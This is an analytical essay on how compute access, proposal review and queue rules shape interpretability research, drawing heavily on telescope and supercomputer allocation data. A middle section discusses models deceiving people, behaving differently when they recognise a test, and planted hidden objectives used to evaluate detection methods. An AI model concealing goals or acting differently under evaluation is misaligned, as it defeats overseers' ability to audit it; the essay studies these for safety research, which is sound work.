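Even tiny models can be hard to understand. An episode of the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) presents AlgZoo, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. Its creators have not managed to fully understand one with just 432. In *the pea the mouse and the llm*, an interpretability researcher compares small models to laboratory mice and complains of being repeatedly asked for proof that results will apply to large language models. If that experience is common, researchers who choose small models do so despite their audience's skepticism.

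**Researchers favor models that already have tools and earlier results.** Training a sparse autoencoder is expensive, so many researchers use published ones. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) studies publicly released models and autoencoders in order to test the ones practitioners use. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such tools, lists autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but much of its catalogue covers smaller models.

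*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, with 500 million, among its four models. Researchers had studied GPT-2 extensively and Qwen hardly at all, even though Qwen is much more capable. Hardware explains none of this difference, because either model runs on a laptop. Qwen's age explains some of it, since the model was only about seven months old at the time.

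**Smaller models allow more comparisons.** *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders, covering every combination of five designs, six levels of sparsity and three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Processing the same text takes about 200 times as much arithmetic with a 405-billion-parameter model as with a 2-billion-parameter one, so a group with a fixed compute budget would have to give up most of the comparisons to study the larger model. This explanation for choosing small models overlaps with limited access, since a larger compute allowance would ease the trade-off, but an account on a shared platform with a tight quota would not.

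**Capable small models arrived late.** A paper published in mid-2023 may report experiments that began on GPT-2 a year earlier. Other sciences also lag behind the newest models. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) analysed the use of large pretrained AI models across more than half a million papers. In every field, researchers typically used models at least three years old, and by 2024 the average model developers built was 6.9 times as large as the average model scientists used. These figures include many image models, which tend to be smaller than language models. Most of these scientists never looked inside a model, so some of the lag has nothing to do with interpretability. Access could still be a cause, because Trišović and colleagues consider cost and technical difficulty a plausible reason for the lag across science.

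Researchers can change models quickly. Dunivin (2026) found in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* that among scientific papers using a single family of language models, the share using open-weight ones reached 44% in 2026. Chinese families such as Qwen and DeepSeek drove the recent growth, while use of Llama and Mistral fell between 2025 and 2026. Interpretability researchers whose 2026 papers still use Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, both released in 2024, seem slow to switch by comparison. One likely reason is that autoencoders have already been published for those models.

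### What data would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Lack of access | Groups move to larger models soon after they get an account that lets them |
| Small models are enough | Groups with plenty of GPUs still choose small models for the same questions |
| Tools and earlier results | Work on a model rises after someone publishes autoencoders for it, although it is no easier to run |
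| Cheap repetition | Papers on larger models report fewer runs but similar total computing |
| Late arrival | The share of papers on weak models falls over time, even among groups whose hardware stays the same |

Some scattered evidence suggests that small models are enough for some purposes. OpenAI has far more GPUs than any university, yet it still trains small models designed to have interpretable circuits, which are one of the collections on Neuronpedia. The European pilot, whose participants mostly used the smaller models, is weaker evidence.

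A proper test would record the models, hardware and number of runs in each paper, and the computing available to the group. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) compares the GPUs reported in papers across senior authors' affiliations, subjects and stages of model development. The same approach would work for interpretability, and AI models can now do the reading. For *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), eight AI models each classified up to 186 claims from 57 papers, using about 1,468 requests in total.

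However, papers record only what researchers ended up doing. NDIF could use its own records to check whether successful applicants to its Llama 405B pilot later published on larger models than unsuccessful applicants did. The two groups may have differed from the start, but both had at least asked to use the large model.

### What NDIF's users have studied

NDIF lists 32 papers that used its services, at conferences including ICLR and NeurIPS. It asks researchers to email when they publish, so the list may be incomplete. Its conference abstract names three subjects its users have worked on: how models represent concepts across languages, how they process sentences, and theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe.

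The abstract doesn't link these subjects to particular models, but we can judge which of them need a large one. *MIB* reasonably says that a model should generally be able to do a task well before anyone analyses how it does it. Small models can handle basic grammar and several languages, so researchers could study at least some of the questions about sentences and multilingual concepts without NDIF. Theory of mind is more likely to need a large model. Suppose Anna puts her keys in a drawer and Ben moves them while she is out. A model that can't work out where Anna will look has no working mechanism for tracking her belief, so a researcher who looks for one will find nothing or something misleading.

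Even a full list of papers on models above 70 billion parameters wouldn't show that NDIF had changed anyone's research questions, because users choose to sign up, and those who already want to study large models have the most reason to. Without NDIF, some might have rented GPUs or worked with a company, others might have studied the same question in an 8-billion-parameter model, and a few might have dropped the question.

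### Do findings on small models hold in larger ones?

Limited access matters largely because results from small models may not carry over reliably to large ones. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) says it is uncertain whether techniques developed on small models will transfer to frontier systems. Another review, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), notes that many findings fail to generalise across model designs or even training runs.

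Some findings hold across model sizes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tests whether the automatic descriptions of an autoencoder's parts still fit when the text changes language, script or wording. Its main analysis uses Gemma-3-27B, and the core pattern also appeared in the 1B and 12B versions. A check on Llama-3.1-8B, from another family, gave qualitatively similar results. A researcher with one modest GPU could have found the same pattern in the smallest model, but could not have checked whether it held in the largest.

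*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows where transfer can fail. The four larger Pythia models, with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, got at least 92.9% of the test items right. The smallest, with 70 million, got 30 to 67% right, and several measurements of its circuits differed from those of the larger models. The difference appeared at the size where the model was no longer good at the task, as one would expect from the condition in *MIB*. For a simple task, only very small models fall below that point, but for a harder one, every model a university group can run could fall below it.

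Researchers may also mistake the effects of a model's design for the effects of its size. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens, and in many newer models groups of heads share some of their calculations to save memory. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three kinds of circuit in six models. In the models with shared calculations, a circuit tended to concentrate in one or two heads and stayed stable when the input changed. In models of similar size without this sharing, circuits were more spread out and harder to disable cleanly.

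Six models are too few to be conclusive, since newer models also differ from older ones in their training. If the result holds, GPT-2 is a poor guide to Llama 405B partly because it uses the older design. Llama-3.1-8B shares the 405B model's design and might be a better stand-in for it than its size suggests. A platform that offered several sizes from one family would let researchers test this directly.

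### Safety questions that need a capable model

Researchers can only study a behaviour in a model that is capable of it, and this is especially restrictive in safety research. A model has to represent what someone believes and how to change that belief before it can deceive them deliberately, and it has to recognise a test before it can behave differently under one. Researchers can look for early versions of these abilities in a small model, but they can't assume that a more capable model uses the same mechanism.

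Anthropic's audits found that two of its own models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2, differed considerably in their awareness of being tested. The models differ in more than capability, and both are closed, so the audit figures can't isolate the effect of size. Still, the difference suggests that a result on an open model from 2024 may be a poor guide to a current model.

Hidden objectives are easier to study in small models because researchers can plant them, usually by training an existing model further on examples of the unwanted behaviour or on invented documents that describe it. Interpretability methods often find these planted behaviours easily. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) followed up a concern that adding the behaviour after the main training makes it unrealistically easy to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, they found that the methods' success depends strongly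 on how the model was trained.

A larger model wouldn't solve that problem, because a group could plant a goal in Llama 405B by the same method and get an equally flattering result. More realistic tests may require more retraining than a shared platform allows. If so, the platform would push researchers towards the easier test cases even if it gave them access to much larger models.

Research on written-out reasoning shows how hard it can be to tell whether a small model is good enough. GPT-2 can't reason usefully in writing, so for years this subject needed a large model. By January 2026, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) included an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and every model in the study ran on a single 80 GB GPU. Goodfire can now intervene in the reasoning of Kimi K2 Thinking, which is more than a hundred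 times larger than that Llama. The Llama learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's text, but its internal calculations may be quite different. To find out, researchers would have to run the same interventions on both models.

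## What kinds of project does proposal review favour?

Running the same interventions on a large model and a small one takes hardware that many other researchers also want. NDIF shares its hardware through a queue, and the European pilot was too small to show what kinds of project its selectors preferred. Telescope committees have chosen between proposals for decades, and several observatories have published the results. Most measurements of what proposal review favours therefore come from astronomy, and applying them to interpretability is an inference.

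### From the call to the ranked list

An observatory first issues a call for proposals. Each team explains the science, requests observing time and names a principal investigator (PI), who speaks for the project. A committee of astronomers grades the proposals, usually meets to discuss them, and ranks them. The observatory then allocates time in order of rank until none is left. De Becker (2026), in *How to access astronomical observation facilities?*, adds that the observatory's specialists commonly check, at the same time, whether the instrument can do what the team wants.

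Astronomers submitted 2,930 proposals for Cycle 5, the fifth annual round of the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), a record for any major observatory. The observing projects requested 99,782 hours and received 8,009, an oversubscription (time requested divided by time available) of about 12.5. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz (2026), in *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*, count 254 accepted programmes, including 24 that analyse archived data and need no new observations. The organisers disqualified 75 proposals for breaking rules, such as exceeding the page limit or revealing who was on the team, and about one in eleven of the rest was accepted.

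More than 500 astronomers took part in the review, and the size of a request determined who read it. External reviewers graded most observing projects of up to 20 hours without meeting. Projects of up to 130 hours went to 18 panels that met online, and larger ones went to two committees that met in person. The panels and committees graded all their proposals first, then discussed only the top 30 to 35%. A proposal that needs someone to argue for it can therefore be rejected without being discussed.

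Each panel started with hours in proportion to what its applicants had requested. Reviewers chose which exoplanet projects went ahead, but the total time for exoplanets depended largely on how much astronomers had asked for. If an interpretability platform copied this rule, a subject whose researchers had been discouraged from applying would lose hours before any reviewer had read a proposal. In the earlier example of the 100 groups, forty wanted to search for hidden goals but only ten applied, so the subject's starting hours would be based on ten requests.

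Panels also checked for proposals whose results would largely overlap. JWST's policy does not forbid such pairs, but reviewers may reject the second project as an inefficient use of the telescope. Applicants heard the outcome in March 2026, five months after the October deadline. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs the selection, plans a similar calendar for Cycle 6 and expects to allocate up to 7,700 hours.

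De Becker estimates that in a typical round a few per cent of proposals are weak, a few per cent are excellent, and the other 80 to 90% are good or very good. He thinks this leads some reviewers to look for reasons to reject. This is one astronomer's judgement rather than a measurement, but if it is roughly right, JWST's reviewers rejected far more good projects than weak ones, and small differences in taste could have decided which good projects were rejected.

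### How often reviewers disagree

The best data on those differences come from ALMA, an array of radio antennas in Chile. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) analysed more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews from 13 rounds between 2011 and 2025. In the first eight rounds, panels of six to eight astronomers each read about 100 proposals, dropped roughly the bottom 30% and met to discuss the rest.

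In 2021 ALMA moved most proposals to distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. Each team names a reviewer, who ranks ten other proposals from 1 to 10 without a panel discussion. If the reviewer doesn't finish, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal. The number of reviewers rose from about 150 to about 1,000 a round, and they now include students.

Under the new system, 26% of proposals received both the best possible rank and the worst from different reviewers. A short calculation helps to put this in proportion. If all ten reviewers of a proposal ranked at random, the chance that it would get at least one 1 and at least one 10 would be

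1 − 2 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 41%

ALMA's reviewers agree slightly more than that. When two reviewers had read the same two proposals, they ranked them in the same order 56 to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Before they met, panel members agreed no more than reviewers in distributed review. Carpenter and Corvillón used the panels' original scores to simulate how their members would have ranked sets of ten proposals, and the typical spread of ranks differed from that in distributed review by only 1.5%. Discussion helped somewhat, raising agreement on pairs to between 63 and 71% and reducing the share of proposals ranked both best and worst in the simulation to 17%.

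Two panels may approve different proposals from the same pool, even when the members of each panel agree among themselves. *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* (Reid, 2014) notes that on the few occasions when separate Hubble panels ranked the same proposals, they agreed on only 50 to 60% of the approved set. If an interpretability platform accepted ten projects out of 100, other reviewers might have chosen four or five different ones, so a single round would be weak evidence of whether its reviewers favoured a subject.

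A smaller trial supports the finding that applicants are about as consistent as committees. At the European Southern Observatory, 167 applicants each judged eight proposals that the usual committees were also reviewing. Singh Chawla (2020), in *Distributed peer review passes test for allocating telescope slots*, reports no significant difference between how often applicants agreed with each other and how often committee members did.

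Reviewers' inexperience also seems to matter less than expected. When ALMA reviewers rated one another's written comments without knowing who wrote them, they rated students' comments about as highly as senior astronomers', and judged 10% of all comments to be of low quality. The result is encouraging for a young field with few senior reviewers, although only 21% of those eligible took part in the survey.

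### Newcomers, veterans and the range of topics

Reviewers can disagree about individual proposals and still show a consistent preference across thousands of them. At ALMA, proposals from principal investigators (PIs) applying for the first or second time ranked below average under both panel and distributed review. By their third round, PIs had reached the average. Proposals from PIs who had applied in every round since 2011 ranked above average with panels, but this advantage shrank significantly under distributed review.

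Newcomers may write weaker proposals because they have had less practice. Those who keep failing may also give up, which leaves a stronger group of veterans. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) found a similar pattern at XMM-Newton, a European X-ray telescope, where acceptance rose from about 35% for PhD students to about 45% for senior researchers. It lists both explanations, along with a possible bias towards people late in their careers, but the data can't distinguish between these three explanations.

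The veterans' loss of ground at ALMA is easier to explain. It began in 2019, when ALMA shuffled the names on each proposal so that reviewers could not tell who led the team. Applicants did not start reviewing one another in the main call until 2021, so Carpenter and Corvillón consider anonymity a more likely cause than the new reviewers. But ALMA also removed the names altogether in 2021, so nobody can measure the effect of either 2021 change alone.

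Rankings also varied by location. Proposals from North America and Europe ranked above average under both systems, and those from Chile, East Asia and other regions ranked below. East Asian PIs have gained ground since 2022, the second year of distributed review. Carpenter and Corvillón suggest that compulsory reviewing may have shown them what a competitive proposal looks like, though Chilean PIs did the same reviewing without a comparable gain. If so, the effect on the research agenda is uncertain, because applicants who study what wins may write better proposals or more similar ones.

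To measure the range of topics, Carpenter and Corvillón took the top 15% of proposals in each round, close to the share that ALMA can accept, and counted how many of ALMA's 58 subject keywords appeared among them. On average, these proposals included 87% of the keywords that applicants had used, under both panels and distributed review. In a second test, software sorted the proposals into 100 topics by their wording. The top proposals covered 75% of these topics under panels and 79% under distributed review. Applicants who each ranked ten proposals, without seeing the whole field, did not produce a narrower list than committees that could discuss the balance of topics.

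This result is weaker than it looks, because a keyword counts as present if just one proposal under it is accepted. Suppose 20 teams propose work under one keyword and ALMA picks 15% of all proposals at random. The chance that at least one of the 20 is accepted is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or 96%. With only five proposals it is 56%. The measure therefore depends heavily on how many teams propose a topic, and reviewers could cut a popular topic to a third of its expected share while its keyword still counted as present.

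Some topics fare worse than others. For a few keywords, only 6 to 10% of proposals reached the top 15%, while for others 20 to 31% did, and these differences persisted across both systems. They may reflect shared preferences, the strength of the proposals, or the resources that projects need. At Hubble, 30% of Solar System proposals succeeded in Cycles 17 to 20, compared with 16% of those on active galactic nuclei. Reid attributes the differences between subjects mainly to the resources that a typical project needs.

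Keywords also describe subjects, not methods. Carpenter and Corvillón acknowledge that their measures would miss a preference for familiar techniques or safe ideas. The 87% excludes keywords that nobody used in a given round, so the figure would not fall if astronomers stopped proposing a topic.

In the National Science Foundation's trial, a bonus for good reviewing could have discouraged reviewers from supporting risky proposals. ALMA's experience doesn't show whether this would happen either, because ALMA penalises unfinished reviews but doesn't reward reviewers for agreeing with the group. The trial itself might have answered the question, but Singh Chawla reports that the foundation did not release its results.

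### What changed when Hubble hid the names

Hubble is a better test of anonymity because STScI kept its review panels when it hid applicants' names. It hid them because proposals led by men had succeeded more often than those led by women in each of ten successive rounds from 2001 to 2012. Chance could explain the gap in any one round, but is unlikely to explain ten gaps in the same direction.

One possible cause, noticed by outside consultants who watched Hubble's Cycle 25 panels, is that about 60% of the discussions touched on the team's qualifications, previous work or citations (Sembach, *STScI Dual-Anonymous Peer Reviews*, 2021). The preliminary grades showed no systematic difference between men and women, but the final results did. Discussion made ALMA's reviewers more consistent, but at Hubble it also seems to have let reputation affect the results.

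In 2018 STScI introduced dual-anonymous review, in which proposers and reviewers do not know each other's identities. Applicants may not identify earlier work as their own. Observers called levellers sit in on the panels and can stop a discussion if it turns to the proposers.

In Hubble's first anonymous round, 12 of 138 proposals from women succeeded (8.7%), compared with 28 of 351 from men (8.0%), according to Mother Jones' *What Happens When You Double Blind Astronomers?* (2018). *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation* (Strolger and Natarajan, 2019) calls the results impressive, but one fewer success would have brought the women's rate down to the men's. The round was also unusual in its timing and limited focus, which STScI's *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review* describes as a one-off that followed a delay to JWST.

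Averages over several rounds are more informative. The first two rows of the table come from Reid's counts, and the last two from figures Reid later supplied to *ESA Science Programme Missions*.

| Hubble rounds | What reviewers could see | Men's success | Women's success | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles 11–20 | PI named | 23.5% | 18.1% | 5.4 |
| Cycle 21 | PI named | 23.5% | 21.8% | 1.7 |
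| Cycles 22–25 | Names shown less prominently | 25.1% | 22.2% | 2.9 |
| Cycles 26–29 | No names | 16.2% | 14.8% | 1.4 |

The gap between men's and women's success rates has narrowed, but much of the fall came before review became fully anonymous. Sembach compares an average gap of 5 points before the change with 1 point in the first three rounds after it. He also says that the earlier steps, such as replacing first names with initials, had no significant effect. The table suggests that full anonymity explains less of the fall than his comparison implies. Success rates also fell overall, which shrinks any gap measured in points. Men's proportional lead fell from 30% in Cycles 11–20 to 13% in Cycles 22–25, and then to 9%. At XMM-Newton, which had not adopted dual-anonymous review, men led by 10% over 20 rounds.

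The change among newcomers is much larger. In Cycle 25, 21 of 340 accepted proposals (6%) came from people who had never led a Hubble project. Sembach counts 51 of 182 (28%) in Cycle 27 and 55 of 168 (33%) in Cycle 28. The increase has lasted. STScI's *HST Cycle 33* (2025) lists 41 first-time PIs among 136 (30%).

Sembach doesn't say how many newcomers applied. Reviewers may have treated them better once the names were removed, or more of them may have applied because they expected a fair hearing. The second would be a case of anticipation helping a platform. Either way, the new PIs may not have brought new questions, because a newcomer trained in an established group may well propose what that group would have proposed.

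### Does earlier success bring more time?

Experience may still count when reviewers can't see names. Williams (2026), in *An update to 'Allocating time on scientific platforms in outer space'*, studied 1,208 observing programmes that JWST accepted in its first five rounds and asked what predicts the number of hours each received. The model allowed for team size, country, instruments and several other factors. PIs who had already led a JWST programme received about 19% more time than those who had not. (The coefficient is 0.17 on the natural logarithm of hours, and e^0.17 is about 1.19.)

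This association is significant across all five rounds (p < 0.01), but not across the first three (p = 0.11) or within Cycle 5 alone. The estimates for single rounds go up and down, so the data support an average advantage but not one that grows every year.

Williams included only accepted programmes, so the result can't show whether experienced PIs are more likely to be accepted. It also doesn't show that reviewers favoured them, because people who have run one JWST programme may ask for a larger one next time. Williams considers this explanation plausible, but also suggests that reviewers may recognise a team from the earlier programmes it cites, even though proposals are anonymous. Comparing the hours that experienced and new PIs requested would help to decide between these explanations.

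In JWST's Cycle 5, 111 of the 240 people leading accepted programmes (46%) had not led a JWST programme before.

### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

Research on grants and journals comes closer to measuring novelty. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes a grant competition at a medical research university in which the researchers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 reviewers. They counted a proposal as novel if it combined medical keywords that earlier papers had not combined. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field.

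Random assignment makes the finding about reviewers' own fields fairly secure, because the same proposal went to reviewers whose fields were nearer to or further from its topic. The finding about novelty is less secure, since researchers can't assign novelty at random and the most novel proposals may have been weaker in other ways.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, found scientists more willing to take risks. They asked researchers to choose between hypothetical proposals with different reviewer scores. When the average score was the same, respondents tended to prefer the proposal that reviewers disagreed about. Respondents risked nothing by making hypothetical choices, and a proposal that divides reviewers isn't necessarily novel, but the result counts against the idea that scientists dislike risk in every setting.

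Journals provide stronger contrary evidence. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, examined more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals and measured each manuscript's novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in its reference list were. Editors accepted the most novel fifth at a rate 6.5 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth. Novel manuscripts that were also well grounded in conventional literature were accepted even more often.

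These results may be compatible. A journal reviewer can see whether a new idea worked, but a proposal reviewer has to guess because nobody has run the experiment yet. If that explains the difference, access committees have the harder task, since they judge proposals.

### Feasibility and the need for a large model

Reviewers who ask whether an interpretability project is feasible may be asking whether the hardware can run it, whether the team is competent, or whether the idea will work. Each question has a different effect on what gets researched, so a platform's reviewers should ask them separately.

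Staff are best placed to judge whether an experiment fits the hardware, which they can work out from the size of the model, the number of runs and the activations the experiment has to store. Hubble's reviewers set technical concerns aside unless staff tell them of a serious problem. The European pilot selected projects partly on feasibility, which is reasonable as long as a low feasibility score doesn't bias the judgement of the science.

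Hubble again offers a useful model for assessing competence. Jones (2026), in *HST Cycle 34*, tells reviewers to assume that the team can do the work, and reviewers do not see the team's statement of expertise. Under the procedure Sembach describes, panels looked at expertise only after ranking the science, and by early 2021 they had found no team unqualified. A platform that requires a record in interpretability up front will favour people who trained where GPUs were plentiful. A short test run would be a more direct check on whether a beginner might waste shared time.

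Whether an idea will work is the hardest question to judge fairly, because reviewers naturally look for preliminary results, and some projects can't get them from a small model. Suppose two groups apply for time on Llama 405B. One studies how models recall that the Colosseum is in Rome, and has a clean result from the 8-billion-parameter version. The other studies what changes inside a model when it suspects it is being tested, but the small model shows no sign of suspecting this. The first proposal looks more feasible, although the second group has the better reason to use the large model.

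If reviewers rewarded pilot results, they would favour questions that researchers can already study without the platform. This would put safety research at a large disadvantage, because it often needs a capable model.

### Unfamiliar methods

An unfamiliar method can lose even if no reviewer objects to novelty. Suppose ten reviewers rank ten proposals. All of them rank a study using sparse autoencoders third, while five rank a proposal for a new technique first and five rank it last. The average ranks are 3 and 5.5. If the platform selects by average rank, the sparse autoencoder study places well above the new technique, although no reviewer thought it was the best proposal.

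How much this matters depends on the competition. An average of 5.5 is in the middle of the field, so the new technique might be accepted at the European pilot's rate of 55% but would have no chance at JWST's rate of 9%. As a platform becomes more popular, the projects it accepts could become more conventional even if the reviewers and their instructions stay the same. Respondents in Carson and colleagues' study would have given divisive proposals some credit, but an average does not reflect disagreement.

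Interpretability researchers already disagree about which research is worth pursuing. Gao and Nanda's team, for example, differ over whether to try to understand small models completely. A sound proposal could rank high or low depending on which side a reviewer takes. If the panel is small, the choice of reviewers might affect which research gets done more than the written criteria do.

Hiding names would help less in such a small field, because reviewers can easily recognise a team that proposes to study its own specially trained models or extend its own software. But STScI aims to keep the discussion on the science rather than to make guessing impossible, and an interpretability platform could adopt the same goal even if reviewers recognised half the teams.

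### Projects that may find nothing

A search for hidden goals may well find none, and reviewers might see that as a poor use of scarce GPUs. The telescope studies do not sort proposals by how likely they were to produce a null result, so we can't use them to estimate how much reviewers would penalise such a search. But reviewers can work out in advance how much a null result would be worth.

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has a hidden goal, and d the chance that the method would detect one. If the method never raises a false alarm, the probability that the model has a hidden goal after a search finds nothing is

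p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 20%. If the method detects nine goals out of ten, a null result lowers the probability to about 2%, which could change a decision about releasing the model. If the method detects three out of ten, a null result lowers the probability only to 15%.

Reviewers who ask only how likely a project is to find something will give both searches the same low mark. They should instead ask applicants for the detection rate, which researchers can estimate on models with planted goals. The estimate depends on how those models were trained, so applicants should report rates for several kinds of training. Reviewers should expect the method to do worse on a goal that nobody planted.

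JWST's treatment of overlapping projects would cause a related problem on an interpretability platform. Reviewers might see duplication when two teams propose the same intervention on different models, or when a team wants to repeat a published experiment on a second training run. But repeating the work is often the only way to learn whether a result is general. STScI approves repeat observations that have a clear scientific justification. A platform that adopted this rule would need to say in its call for proposals that checking an earlier result counts as a clear justification.

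## How do quotas, project sizes and queue order change the experiments people attempt?

After approving a project, a facility must still decide how much time it gets and when it runs. At ALMA, where applicants now review one another's proposals, projects have become much larger. Carpenter and Corvillón found that, excluding Large Programs, the median time requested on its main array of 12-metre antennas nearly tripled between Cycle 4 (2016) and Cycle 12 (2025). The available time grew only from about 3,000 to 4,300 hours. ALMA accepted an average of about 420 proposals a cycle in Cycles 4 to 7 but only about 250 in Cycles 8 to 12, although astronomers submitted roughly as many as before.

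In its early years, ALMA encouraged short proposals so that more astronomers could use the telescope and less time was at risk if something went wrong. By Cycle 8 it was encouraging longer, more ambitious ones. Requests for less than 10 hours then ranked worse than they had under the old panels, while requests for 40 to 50 hours ranked better. Carpenter and Corvillón think the new guidance explains this shift better than the switch to distributed review, which happened in the same cycle. Requests also grew, but astronomers might have asked for more time even without the guidance, because earlier results had made more sophisticated projects possible.

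A 45-hour project takes the place of nine 5-hour ones, and the loss is greatest for subjects that few people propose. ALMA accepted about 25% of proposals in Cycles 4 to 7 and 15% in Cycles 8 to 12. If it had chosen at random, a topic with five proposals would have had a 76% chance of at least one acceptance in the earlier period and 56% in the later one. Carpenter and Corvillón's finding that ALMA's range of topics held steady doesn't reflect this drop, because they compared the top 15% of proposals in every cycle to separate the reviewers' choices from the falling number of places.

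Large projects can answer questions that small ones can't. The random noise in a radio observation falls with the square root of the observing time, so a 40-hour observation can detect a signal about a third as strong as the weakest one detectable in 4 hours. Ten 4-hour observations of different objects would miss a signal that faint. But astronomers often need a short observation to find out whether a long one is worthwhile, and a facility that favours ambitious projects makes the short one harder to get.

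### Less paperwork for small requests

The American ACCESS programme makes small requests easy and reviews large ones more closely. It gives most projects credits, which researchers exchange for time on particular machines. According to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, one credit covers about one core-hour (one processor core for one hour) or 1 GB of storage, and a GPU-hour takes more credits than a core-hour. The credit limits in the table come from the documentation for Jetstream2, one of the systems researchers can use with these credits.

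| Project type | Credit limit | What applicants write | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | An abstract | At any time, usually within two weeks |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | One page | At any time, usually within two weeks |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | Three to five pages | At any time, by members of the review committee |
| Maximize | Not awarded in credits | A full proposal | Twice a year, by the whole panel |

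In the first three types, researchers receive up to half of the credits at the start and can claim the rest after submitting a short progress report. Graduate students can lead Explore and Discover projects.

Small allocations granted in return for an abstract make it easy to try an idea that may fail. On an interpretability platform, they could help with safety questions that only make sense in a large model. A few hours on Llama 405B would let a group collect the preliminary results that reviewers want and a small model can't supply.

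The limits also give researchers a reason to cut experiments down. ACCESS enforces them strictly and encourages people to make their work fit. A group that needs slightly more than 3 million credits has to either write a full proposal and wait for the next round, or drop some of its runs. Splitting the work into several small projects doesn't help, because ACCESS caps the total for any one research grant at the Accelerate limit (*Prepare Requests*). An interpretability group might keep its main result but give up the second model or extra sets of prompts that would show how general that result is.

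When work already has a peer-reviewed grant, ACCESS's reviewers do not reassess its scientific merit and concentrate on whether the methods are suitable and the computing plan is efficient. This saves effort, but it also passes on the preferences of the agencies that awarded the grants. Researchers without such a grant must also convince the reviewers of their work's scientific merit, and those without any funding can have only one project.

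When the panel recommends much more time than the machines can supply, a formula cuts large awards by more than small ones and gives priority to projects with NSF grants. In the round that closed in September 2024, however, ACCESS still had capacity left after awarding time to 90 Maximize projects, which received 90% of what they had requested on average (ACCESS, 2024). For those projects, the main drawbacks of a large request were the extra paperwork and the wait.

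### Computers reserved for very large projects

The US Department of Energy takes almost the opposite approach with its most powerful computers. Its INCITE programme allocates up to 60% of the time on Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* sets the expected range for 2027 awards at 500,000 to 2 million node-hours (a node-hour is one server running for an hour). INCITE may reject requests for less than a fifth of the average award. A project should also normally use about 20% or more of some part of the machine, such as its processors, memory or network.

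The rule makes sense for these computers, whose fast connections let thousands of nodes work on a single problem. Work that doesn't need those connections can usually run somewhere cheaper. But most experiments on model internals would fall far below the 20% mark. *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026) lists 9,856 nodes for Frontier, each with 512 GB of GPU memory. Two nodes can hold Llama 405B at 2 bytes per parameter. A fifth of the machine could hold 985 copies, which would finish the sweep of 1,260 patched runs after one or two runs each.

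INCITE accepts some projects made up of many separate runs, but applicants must show that the work would take unreasonably long on a smaller machine, and they need software that manages the runs automatically. A search for a rare behaviour across hundreds of millions of prompts might qualify, but fifty small experiments, each designed after seeing the result of the last, almost certainly would not.

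Competition for INCITE time is strong, though much weaker than for JWST time. For 2026, applicants requested 2.2 times the time available on Frontier and 1.8 times that on Aurora. INCITE accepted 75 of 142 proposals. Reviewers judged 88% of the proposals, about 125, to be meritorious, so INCITE turned down roughly 50 of those.

Berrill and colleagues break the awards down by machine and career stage but not by field, so their figures don't show which fields gained or lost. Their examples of successful subjects range from supernovae and seismology to batteries and protein folding. INCITE therefore spans several fields, and its size rule may matter more within fields than between them. A climate scientist who needs one very detailed simulation of the atmosphere can more easily make the case for an award than a colleague who wants to compare a few hundred coarse ones.

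Researchers less than ten years past their doctorate who had never led an INCITE project accounted for 23% of the time requested on Frontier and 19% of the time awarded. On Aurora, their shares were 18% and 13%. Reviewers rated 89% of their proposals in the high or middle band of merit, so weak proposals don't seem to be the main reason for the gap. INCITE expects evidence that a team's software runs efficiently at large scale, which may be harder for a new group to produce. Applicants can ask the computing centres for a smaller amount of time to run the necessary tests.

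By contrast, most jobs on Owens, an ordinary research computing cluster in Ohio, were small and short. Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Owens cluster history by the numbers* shows that researchers ran 36 million jobs from 2016 to 2025, of which 96.6% used at most one node and 79.2% finished within an hour. Only 2,949 jobs used more than 81 nodes, but 81 was the default maximum. The count therefore reflects the centre's rule as well as what researchers wanted, and it can't show how many would have run larger jobs if they could.

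### Who goes first

A queue can favour large or small experiments even after everyone has received an allocation. Simulation code from ORNL, the laboratory that runs the Frontier supercomputer, reproduces Frontier's rule for ordering jobs. A job that needs at least 5,645 nodes enters the queue as if it had already waited eight days. A job that needs 1,882 to 5,644 nodes gets a four-day head start, and smaller jobs get none.

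Aurora's operators also put larger jobs first, and they usually give the largest an extra boost at the start of each week. Under ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy*, a project that has used up its time can, for most of the year, keep running jobs in the regular queues until it reaches 125% of its allocation, but only if those jobs fill at least 20% of the machine. Its smaller jobs drop to low priority.

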